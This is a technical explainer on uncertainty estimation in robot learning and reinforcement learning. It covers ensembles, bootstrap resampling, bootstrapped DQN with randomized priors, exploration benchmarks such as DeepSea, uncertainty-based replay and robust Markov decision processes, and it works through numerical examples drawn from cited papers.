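# Uncertainty Estimation in Robot Learning and Reinforcement Learning: Ensembles, Bootstrapping and Robust Methods

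## What the uncertainty of a learned policy is, and how an ensemble measures it

Uncertainty estimation in robot learning and reinforcement learning measures how wrong a learned controller's predictions may be. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward instead of explicit instruction. The trained controller produces an action for every input, and its actions in unfamiliar conditions look no different from those it has practiced for thousands of hours. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) describe how robots that run on large general-purpose controllers tend to move erratically with full confidence in unfamiliar scenes, where stopping or asking a person for help would be safer.

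Engineers have a few standard tools for handling uncertainty in a learned policy. An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task. Where their predictions differ widely, the training data probably did little to constrain them. *Bootstrap resampling* makes the models differ by training each on its own random resample of the data. *Robust optimisation* picks the controller with the best worst-case result over an *uncertainty set*, which is the collection of models or values that the designer treats as possible. Researchers now also apply all of these methods to language models.

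### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels through a building. Its *state* is its position, its speed and anything else that affects what happens next. An *action* is a motor command. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that rises with progress and drops sharply after a collision. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to actions.

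Two other learned parts often stand behind the policy. A *value function*, or critic, estimates the total future reward from a state, or from an action in a state. In the notation that Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

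where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *dynamics model*, or world model, predicts the next state, for instance the robot's speed a tenth of a second after a command. It can serve as a simulator in which the policy practises without breaking anything.

Any of these parts can be wrong, and errors in a dynamics model do more harm than their average size suggests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, and so finds the places where the model overestimates the return. If the model wrongly predicts that the wheels will grip at full speed round one corner, the policy will eventually learn to take that corner at full speed.

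### Two kinds of not knowing

A robot's wheels slip a little on a dry floor, differently each time, and no amount of further driving makes the next slip predictable. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, randomness in the process itself. If the robot has trained only on dry floors and now drives on a freshly mopped one, its models have no basis for predicting what will happen in the next second, but a few drives on wet floors would provide one. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and shrinks with relevant data.

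*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land head or tail and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. The first is the gap between the trained model and the best model of its type, which more data narrows. The second is the gap between that best model and the truth, which comes from choosing the wrong type of model. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists five causes of an uncertain prediction: changing real-world conditions, measurement noise, an unsuitable network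 structure, chance variation in training, and inputs that belong to a different task. Measurement noise is aleatoric, and most of the other causes are epistemic.

The division between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the robot's sensors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Likewise, slipping that seems random without a moisture sensor may be quite predictable with one.

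### The arithmetic of disagreement

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives two formulas for separating the kinds of uncertainty. They apply to a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. An ensemble replaces that distribution with $M$ trained members.

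For a numerical prediction, let member $m$ output a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. Then

$$\text{total variance}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The average of the members' noise variances estimates the aleatoric part. The variance of their means, the *disagreement*, estimates the epistemic part.

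Suppose five members predict that the robot's speed after a command will be 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, each with a noise variance of 0.01. The average prediction is 1.1. The squared deviations from it are 0.01, 0, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.044. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 0.054, about four fifths of which is disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the member that predicts 1.5. Without it, the disagreement among the other four is 0.005, so one unusual training run can dominate the estimate in an ensemble of five. When members predict a whole state rather than a single speed, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the same disagreement formula with the squared distance between vectors.

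For predictions about categories the measure is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the members' entropies:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m\Big)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m).$$

If two ensemble members both give heads a probability of 0.5, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each member's prediction. The difference, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, is 0 because both members predict a fair coin. If one member gives heads 0.01 and the other 0.99, the average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The epistemic part is then about 0.92 bits. The average prediction alone cannot distinguish these two cases. The epistemic part is the mutual information between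 the outcome and the model's parameters, which is how much knowing the right model would, on average, reveal about the outcome.

### How the members come to differ

Identical copies of a network would never disagree, so the members of an ensemble have to differ. The older way to make them differ is bootstrap resampling, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. Each member trains on its own resample, made by drawing $N$ points at random, with replacement, from a data set of $N$ points. The probability that a given point is never drawn is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e\approx0.37$ for large $N$. About 63% of the points therefore appear in a resample, some of them several times. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) explains that the recorded data stand in for the whole population, so variation among resamples stands in for variation among data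 sets that nobody collected.

Resampling has a drawback for neural networks, since each member of the ensemble misses more than a third of the data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead trained every network on all the data and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Training can reach many different solutions depending on the starting weights, and they found that this variation was enough; resampling made their results worse. Each network predicted a variance along with its mean, and they recommended using five networks. These *deep ensembles* became the default baseline for other methods.

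Reinforcement learning has an unrelated use of the word "bootstrapping". There it means updating one estimate from another. In the common method called Q-learning, the error that drives learning is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t).$$

If the robot receives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, then the target is $1+0.9\times10=10$. A current estimate of 8 is 2 below the target, but the target also depends on an estimate, the next state's value. Bootstrapping in this Q-learning sense doesn't randomly redraw data as Efron's procedure does, so "resampling" is the safer word for Efron's. The two are still connected in practice, since Carrasco-Davis and colleagues list Q-learning's bootstrapping as one reason uncertainty is hard to estimate in reinforcement learning, because the targets shift as the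 estimates do.

### Why disagreement might measure ignorance

The argument for treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner holds a *posterior*, a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings given the data. If the ensemble's members were random draws from the posterior, their spread would be the epistemic uncertainty by definition. Nobody can make such draws exactly for a large network, so engineers use a handful of training runs instead. It is an open question whether these runs behave like posterior draws.

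Jain and Bates prove a version of this for resampling. They refit a classifier on many randomly reweighted copies of the data and put the results into the entropy formula. As the data set grows, the ratio of this estimate to the true Bayesian mutual information tends to 1, and both quantities shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ data points. They assume that the model class contains the true process and that the data can identify the parameters.

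To relate the resampling estimate to deep ensembles, Jain and Bates split it into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of examples. On four image and text classification tasks, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. Deep ensembles, which vary only the seed, gave estimates close in size to the seed part and ranked test cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of a sound estimate.

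The theorem and the experiments in that argument are only loosely connected. The theorem concerns exact best fits, and when the best fit is unique, changing the seed has no effect. Yet in the experiments, most of the disagreement comes from the seed. The proof therefore applies mainly to the smaller component, and Jain and Bates acknowledge that its assumptions look tenuous for deep networks.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues further that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's constructions, adapted here to the corridor, every training drive is on dry floor, and dry-floor behaviour carries no information about wet floors. Even a million more dry drives would not reduce the ignorance about wet floors, though a single wet drive could remove it. A single number for epistemic uncertainty therefore does not distinguish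 a need for more of the same data from a need for different data. Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy problem of this type. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 late in training because every member had converged on the same hedged forecast. This result applies when all training runs reach the same best answer, as with networks that learn from a great many simulated problems at once.

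Young analyses an ordinary ensemble of linear models that have more parameters than data points and are trained once on one data set. Training changes the parameters only along directions spanned by the training inputs, so they keep their random starting values along all other directions. The ensemble's variance at a new input $x$ is then $\alpha^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ orthogonal to the training inputs. If the true parameters vary with scale $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which depends on the programmer's choice of $\alpha$.

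Young takes this as evidence that disagreement reflects optimisation rather than ignorance. The formula also permits a milder reading, because the factor is the same for every $x$. In this model, the ensemble ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty and gets only the size of the uncertainty wrong.

### Errors that every member shares

A more fundamental limit is that the spread among members cannot measure a *common error*, a mistake that every member shares. Suppose each member can represent only a straight line from motor command to speed, while the real motor levels off at high commands. Given plenty of data, all five lines nearly coincide. At the top of the range they might all predict 1.8 metres per second where the true speed is 1.2. Their disagreement is then close to zero even though each is wrong by 0.6 metres per second. Adding more members built the same way does not help.

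Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that such an error also corrupts the noise estimate, the other half of the decomposition. When a network learns its own noise variance, whatever it fails to fit is included in that variance. In the motor example, this would add something like $0.6^2=0.36$ to a true variance of 0.01, so the motor would appear very random when in fact the robot has a bad model.

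*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, considers this worry overstated, because the inconsistency vanishes once the models are expressive enough. That resolves the case of the straight lines, but training on finite data can still push a flexible network towards smooth functions. Jiménez and colleagues tested a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on its left side, where there is almost no noise. The networks smoothed over the oscillations, so the ensemble overestimated the noise there and showed little disagreement, although networks of this kind can in principle represent the curve.

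They also trained models on 20 sampled data sets with several random seeds to measure how much predictions vary when both data and seed change. The deep ensemble's disagreement underestimated that variation, and so did the estimates from resampled ensembles. For deep ensembles, this agrees with Jain and Bates, who measured the same missing component and found it the smaller one. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately on held-out data and treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. Even the lower bound is not guaranteed, because in Young's linear model a large starting scale pushes disagreement above the true uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts that the spread of predictions cannot encode bias, but argues that it can be trusted wherever a model's epistemic estimates are calibrated. Checking that calibration requires local data, which the robot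 on the wet floor lacks.

### Explore, avoid or ask

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty have three main uses, which can lead to opposite decisions. For example, the robot's critics might give route A an average value of 10 with a spread of 1, and route B an average of 9 with a spread of 3.

To learn, a robot adds the spread to the value. Route B then scores 12 against 11, so the robot takes the route its models can learn most from. This works only if the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues recall the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks out anything unpredictable gets stuck in front of a source of pure noise. Depeweg and colleagues measured the benefit on wet-chicken, a small benchmark with random dynamics. After 150 rounds of choosing new data by epistemic uncertainty, their model had a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, against 0.57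 when it chose by total uncertainty. On another toy problem, where the two kinds of uncertainty rose together, the choice of measure made no difference.

A robot with fragile cargo subtracts the spread, so A now scores 9 and B only 6, and the robot stays on familiar ground. This approach, called *pessimism*, also protects against the errors that training finds in a dynamics model and that make a policy look better than it is. Robust optimisation serves the same purpose by planning for the worst member of an uncertainty set, such as the set of all floor frictions between two limits.

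The remaining option is to stop and call a person when the spread passes a threshold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace this idea to classifiers with a "reject option" from around 1970. Römer and colleagues use disagreement among robot policies to flag failures during a task. Before deployment, they also use it to decide which tasks a human expert should demonstrate next.

### Ranking and scale

Whether an uncertainty estimate is good enough depends on which of two tests it must pass. The *ranking* test checks whether cases with higher uncertainty have larger errors. It is usually scored with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The *scale* test checks whether the size of the uncertainty matches the size of the error. An estimate that passes this test is *calibrated*, so events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the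 time. For numerical predictions, the standard check is *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside a stated interval. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should contain about 68% of true values, and an interval of two standard deviations about 95%.

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors correctly without having correct coverage, and the reverse is also possible. If a model's errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and its stated standard deviations are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, the ranking is perfect, but no true value lies within one standard deviation of its prediction. A model that gives every prediction an interval of the same well-chosen width can have correct coverage on average, but its intervals can't be used to rank predictions by their likely error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw a related distinction between *marginal*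 coverage, which holds on average over all inputs, and *conditional* coverage, which holds at each input. A robot's intervals could meet a 95% marginal guarantee and still miss the true value on every wet floor, if wet floors are rare.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues encountered the scale problem early. On a standard regression data set, they built 80% intervals from only the spread of five networks' predictions, and the intervals contained 20% of the true values. Part of the shortfall arose because the spread leaves out aleatoric noise. When the networks also learned to predict a variance, coverage was close to the stated levels.

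Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found the same split between ranking and scale in a published ensemble that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. A hundred steps ahead, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error. The one-standard-deviation interval contained 4.6% of the true values, when it should have contained 68%.

Exploration often requires only that the uncertainty estimates rank the options correctly. A pessimistic penalty has an adjustable weight, which can correct for a constant error of scale but not one that varies from state to state. A threshold for asking a person for help can also work with a good ranking, if someone sets it on held-out cases similar to those the robot will face. A robot that must stay two standard deviations away from a wall needs estimates with the right scale.

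How well ensemble disagreement ranks a model's errors may also depend on distance from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested disagreement on DreamerV3, a widely used system that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. The ranking was good near the training data but got worse farther away.

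## Exploring with bootstrapped value functions

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data, so it learns nothing about actions it never tries. The usual remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action in a small fraction ε of steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) showed how badly this can fail and replaced it with an ensemble of value functions. Much of the later work on exploring with ensembles started from this method, called bootstrapped DQN.

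### A reward at the end of a chain

Their test problem is a row of $N$ states, with the agent starting near the left end. The agent receives a small reward at the left end, a large one at the right end, and none in between. Each episode lasts $N+9$ steps, after which the agent returns to the start.

An ε-greedy agent soon finds the small reward, and its greedy action becomes going left. If ε is 0.1, half of its random actions go right, so it goes right with probability 0.05 at each step. Ten such steps in a row happen about once in $10^{13}$ attempts. Choosing left or right with equal probability would raise this to one in 1,024, but each further state would still halve the chance.

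Osband and colleagues give a conservative lower bound of $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on the expected time to learn a chain of $N$ states with any strategy that does not plan its exploration. The 99 appears because they count a chain as learned after a hundred optimal episodes. The bound is 611 episodes for 20 states, about a million for 31 and over half a trillion for 50. To reach the far end, an agent needs what they call *deep exploration*, which means pursuing information over many steps, some of which bring neither reward nor information.

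### One value function for a whole episode

DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network with the Q-learning update. It keeps past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of them. It estimates the next state's value with a *target network*, an older copy of the network that stays fixed for a while.

Bootstrapped DQN gives the network $K$ heads on a shared trunk, so that it outputs $K$ value functions $Q_1,\dots,Q_K$. The heads start from different random weights. Each transition in the buffer carries a mask of $K$ flags, $w_1,\dots,w_K$, and each flag is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Head $k$ learns only from transitions with $w_k=1$, using the error

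$$\delta_k=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k^{-}(s',a')-Q_k(s,a),$$

where $Q_k^{-}$ is that head's own target network. (The experiments used a variant called double DQN, which curbs overestimated values.) With $p=0.5$ each head sees a random half of the data, which is a cheap form of resampling for data that arrive in a stream.

At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes that head's best action at every step until the episode ends. This approximates *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis in proportion to its current belief and acts as if it were true. Methods that draw a whole value function this way are called *randomised value functions*.

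The exploration is deep because the agent keeps the same head for the whole episode. Suppose that three of ten heads assign the highest value to going right everywhere on a chain that takes 20 steps to cross. An agent that follows one head per episode reaches the far end in 30% of episodes. If it drew a new head at every step, it would have to draw one of those three all 20 times, which has a probability of $0.3^{20}$, or about 3 in 100 billion. If it took a majority vote of the heads, it would never go right.

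Even if no head initially favors the right actions, the agent can learn to go right as long as one head overestimates the value of an untried action at the farthest state it has reached. The Q-learning update then carries this high value back along the chain, one state at a time, until going right has the highest estimated value at the start state.

The separate target networks preserve disagreement between the heads as value estimates pass from later states to earlier ones. Suppose three heads value a state at 0, 1 and 2, and an earlier state leads to it without reward. Ignoring discounting, heads with their own targets learn 0, 1 and 2 for the earlier state too. If all three trained towards the average, they would all learn 1, and the uncertainty about the later state would not carry over to the earlier one.

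### Results on the chain and on Atari

Osband and colleagues trained each method for 2,000 episodes on chains of different lengths, with three random seeds. By their bound, exploration without planning should not be expected to learn chains longer than 21 states in that time. They also tested two variants of the same network, one that picked a new head at every step and one that acted on a majority vote of the heads. Only the version that kept one head for a whole episode scaled well to long chains.

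They then tested the method with ten heads on 49 Atari games. It reached human-level scores about 30% sooner than DQN on average, but its peak scores were roughly similar. It averaged 0.62 across 14 games on a measure of reward accumulated over the first 20 million frames, compared with 0.29 for DQN and 0.37 for the best earlier exploration method in the comparison. The extra heads added less than 20% to the running time.

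The results on the hardest games were mixed. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very far apart, the agent reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN received no reward in 200 million frames. However, it did not properly learn from the experience. In Frostbite, the agent advanced quickly until instability in the network made its performance collapse.

Despite its name, bootstrapped DQN did not use resampling in its Atari version. The masking probability $p$ made little difference to the scores, so the Atari experiments set $p = 1$ and trained every head on all the data. The heads then differed only because of their starting weights, as in deep ensembles, and their separate targets.

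### When every reward so far is zero

Disagreement between heads that comes only from their random starting weights can disappear before the agent finds any reward. Until then, every resample of its data contains only zero rewards, so all the heads learn to predict zero for the states the agent has visited, and they may well generalise to zero everywhere else. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) identified this failure and proposed a remedy in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

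They gave each ensemble member a second network $p_k$ with random weights that training never changes. The member's value function is the sum

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+\beta\,p_k(s,a),$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable network and $\beta$ sets the scale of the fixed one. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data. Where there are no data, nothing forces $f_k$ to cancel the fixed network.

Suppose the parcel robot has often driven straight on at a junction, with a total reward of zero, and has never turned off into a side passage. In the table, the first number in each sum comes from the fixed network and the second from the trained one.

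| Action at the junction | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on, tried often | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |
| Turn off, never tried | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 |
| Turn off, after many visits without reward | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 |

In an episode under member 1, the robot turns into the passage because 0.4 is greater than 0. If the passage turns out to be empty, both members learn to offset their fixed networks' outputs there, and member 1 gradually stops favoring it. Only one member needs to have a high value for the robot to explore. If the fixed networks' outputs are equally likely to be positive or negative and training has not yet offset them, the chance that none of 20 members has a positive value for a new action is about one in a million.

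The construction also has a Bayesian justification. For a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $\lambda$, draw parameters $\tilde\theta$ from the prior, add fresh noise to each training target to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

$$\tilde\theta+\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-f_{\tilde\theta}(x_i)-f_{\theta}(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

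The result is an exact draw from the posterior, but the proof does not extend to neural networks. The user also has to choose the scale of the fixed networks using information from outside the data, as with the starting weights in Young's linear ensembles.

The main experiment used a harder version of the chain, now known as DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an $N\times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right incurs a penalty of $0.01/N$, and reaching the bottom right corner earns a reward of 1. The action that moves the agent right also varies from cell to cell. Only one of the $2^N$ action sequences earns the reward, and the small penalties teach a short-sighted agent to avoid moving right. *Delightful Exploration* (2026), which treats DeepSea as a canonical test, notes that a purely greedy agent never finds the reward and that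 an ε-greedy agent needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tested ensembles of 20 on grids up to $N=60$, with up to 500,000 episodes. Resampling alone beat ε-greedy exploration but failed on large grids. Pulling each member's weights back towards their starting values, another way to impose a prior, gave little or no benefit. With fixed prior networks, learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Larger ensembles solved larger grids, though the gains levelled off fairly early.

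The repair also worked on a control problem in which a cart must swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The agent lost reward for moving the cart and gained it only once the pole stood upright near the centre. No other method tested, including a leading algorithm for continuous control, achieved a positive score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the scale of the prior network strongly affected how well the agent explored.

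### Learning from other members' data

In an ensemble of ten, each member learns from all the data but gathers only about a tenth of it. The rest comes from policies that may behave quite differently from its own. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that learning mostly from other members' data can make individual members perform worse than an agent trained alone.

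Lin and colleagues trained bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks on 55 Atari games and tested it both by majority vote and by letting one random member play each episode. In most games, single members scored below an ordinary double DQN agent that had the same amount of data. The same happened in three of four simulated robot tasks, although there they used a smaller replay buffer because it made the effect easier to see. Voting often made up the loss. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat double DQN, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent.

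Voting weakens the 2016 Atari result as evidence for better exploration, because it improves decisions at test time whatever the quality of the data. Lin and colleagues note that earlier papers on bootstrapped DQN often reported only results with voting. The chain results are not affected, since voting cannot help an ensemble that has never reached the reward. Many Atari games are also a weak test of deep exploration because, as the 2016 paper observed, small rewards often lie along the best route, which helps random exploration.

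To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent gathering 90% of the data and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse, by about the same margin as ensemble members trail a single agent. Learning mostly from another policy's data is therefore enough to explain the ensemble members' performance gap. Ensemble members still did better than the second agent, even though their data came from more policies, which suggests that the ensemble's wider coverage of the game helps somewhat.

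The simple remedies were disappointing. A larger replay buffer helped in some robot tasks but not consistently in Atari. Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual members but also made them more alike, so voting helped less. Lin and colleagues propose *cross-ensemble representation learning*, which keeps the networks separate and gives each one extra heads that predict the other members' value functions. The agent never acts on these heads, which are there only to make each network learn features that suit the other members' behaviour as well as its own.

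For ten networks, this adds at most 5% to the number of parameters. In a simulated humanoid walking task, it cut the gap between a single agent and an ensemble member from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. With voting or averaging at test time, it also gave the best scores in Atari and the robot tasks. However, it requires a full network for each member, which may be impractical when the networks are very large.

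### Alternatives to a large ensemble

DeepSea remains the standard test for newer methods, several of which now beat the 2018 ensemble. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) removed the rewards from DeepSea and counted how many states each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. Bootstrapped DQN with prior networks covered grids of size 30 and 35 but not larger ones. The 2018 experiments allowed 500,000 episodes, so this result shows slow exploration more than a hard limit.

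Their own method measures ignorance by setting the agent a practice problem with a known answer. It draws a random value function $f$ and invents the reward that would make $f$ correct:

$$\tilde r_t=f(s_t,a_t)-\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, every term cancels except the first, $f(s_t,a_t)$. A second network $\hat f$ learns to predict this sum by the usual updates. Since $f$ is known, the agent can compute the error $|\hat f-f|$ exactly for any action, even one it has never tried. For each action, the agent adds the largest error over a small ensemble to its ordinary value estimate, and it takes the action with the highest total.

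The method covered every grid, even with a single random function. It also learned faster than bootstrapped DQN on four classic exploration problems and did consistently better on six Atari games, with three runs each. On Atari, it was more evenly matched with other exploration methods.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, uses a single network instead of an ensemble. Before each episode, the algorithm generates 50 artificial transitions between random states, with random rewards between 0 and 1. It mixes them with real transitions using random weights, trains the network briefly on the mixture, and follows that network for the whole episode. The artificial transitions have less influence as real data become informative.

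On a DeepSea grid of size 20, this network learned the task in about 602 episodes, compared with 5,210 for an ensemble of 20 with prior networks. It learned a grid of size 50 in about 1,925 episodes. When Vashishtha removed the invented transitions and kept only the random reweighting of real data, none of ten runs found the reward, repeating the zero-reward failure of 2018. The comparison with the ensemble somewhat favors the new method, because its invented rewards are never negative and have an upper limit equal to the reward at the goal, which makes it optimistic in a way that suits DeepSea very well.

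The sampling rule may itself be a weakness. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, worked with problems small enough to keep an exact Bayesian model of every state. Even there, posterior sampling scaled poorly on DeepSea as the grid grew, while their own algorithm did well. They suspect that drawing new hypotheses too often causes needless exploration when the agent has nearly finished learning. Their algorithm instead gives the agent a reward of

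$$(1-u)\,r+u\,\mathcal{E},$$

where $r$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic uncertainty and $u$ is that uncertainty as a fraction of its maximum. An unfamiliar action therefore counts mainly for what it may teach, and a familiar one for what it pays. How to do this with neural networks remains an open question.

### Choosing what to replay

Uncertainty can also decide which stored transitions an agent should study again. A common technique called *prioritised replay* favours transitions with large prediction errors, but random rewards cause large errors too, however well the agent has learned their average. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues instead set the priority of a transition to

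$$\frac12\log\Big(1+\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mathcal{A}}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the epistemic and $\mathcal{A}$ the aleatoric uncertainty. They derive it from the information that one noisy sample gives about an unknown average. If two transitions both have $\mathcal{E}=0.5$, one with a noise variance of 4 gets a priority of 0.06 and one with a noise variance of 0.1 gets 0.90. Sorting by prediction error would usually put the noisier one first.

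Their $\mathcal{E}$ adds the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the learning target to the usual disagreement. That distance can reveal errors that all members share, which disagreement cannot. This partial check is possible in replay because each stored transition comes with a target, but an agent choosing an untried action has no target to compare against.

They tested the rule on 57 Atari games with an ensemble of ten heads and a masking probability of 0.5. Its median score was higher than that of the same ensemble with ordinary prioritised replay, so the gain did not come from the ensemble alone. They did only three runs per game. The extra heads added about 12% to the training time on a GPU and 60% on a CPU.

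Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler rule with a single network that estimates its own uncertainty. The agent stores a transition twice if it has a positive reward and epistemic uncertainty above a falling threshold. Versions of this rule had the highest average reward on four of five simplified Atari games. In Space Invaders, the better version scored 258, compared with 222 for the next best method. Results on classic control problems were mixed, and both versions did worse than the two main baselines on Mountain Car. The rule cannot help with the zero-reward problem because it duplicates nothing until the agent has found a reward.

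### Ensembles in current practice

Most researchers still explore with ε-greedy or an equally simple method. Wahab and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience, since bootstrapped DQN requires rebuilding the learning algorithm around an ensemble and deciding how long to follow each member. They consider epistemic neural networks even harder to implement, although these networks can match bootstrapped DQN's performance with much less computation.

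Ensembles of value functions are nevertheless common, mostly for steadier or more cautious estimates. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning, lists seven methods that combine their critics by taking a minimum, including one with 50 critics. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* keeps ε-greedy exploration and uses its ensemble only to choose which stored experiences to replay. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with 16 value networks, more than the ten heads of the original Atari agent. The agent averages the networks' estimates to choose an action and explores by taking random actions.

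## Training robot controllers against the worst plausible simulator

A robot trained only in simulation can tolerate far fewer mistakes when it starts work in a real building than an exploring agent can, because the agent's mistakes supply new data. Robust optimisation prepares the robot for this change by planning for the worst member of an uncertainty set, without estimating how uncertain each prediction is.

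### The robust decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robust version replaces the single table of transition probabilities $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of such tables, and the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the world follows $P$. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, "Nature", then picks the worst $P$ for it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, credit the objective to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The set can also contain value estimates or reward models instead of transition tables.

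*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how to build the set from data by putting an interval around the observed frequency of each transition and making it wider where there are fewer observations. The width of the intervals represents epistemic uncertainty, while the probabilities within each table represent aleatoric uncertainty. If the set has a 95% probability of containing the true table, the chosen policy has at least that probability of matching or exceeding its computed worst-case value.

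In an ordinary decision process, the Bellman equation defines the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of plausible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. A planner can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that this operation is a contraction, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

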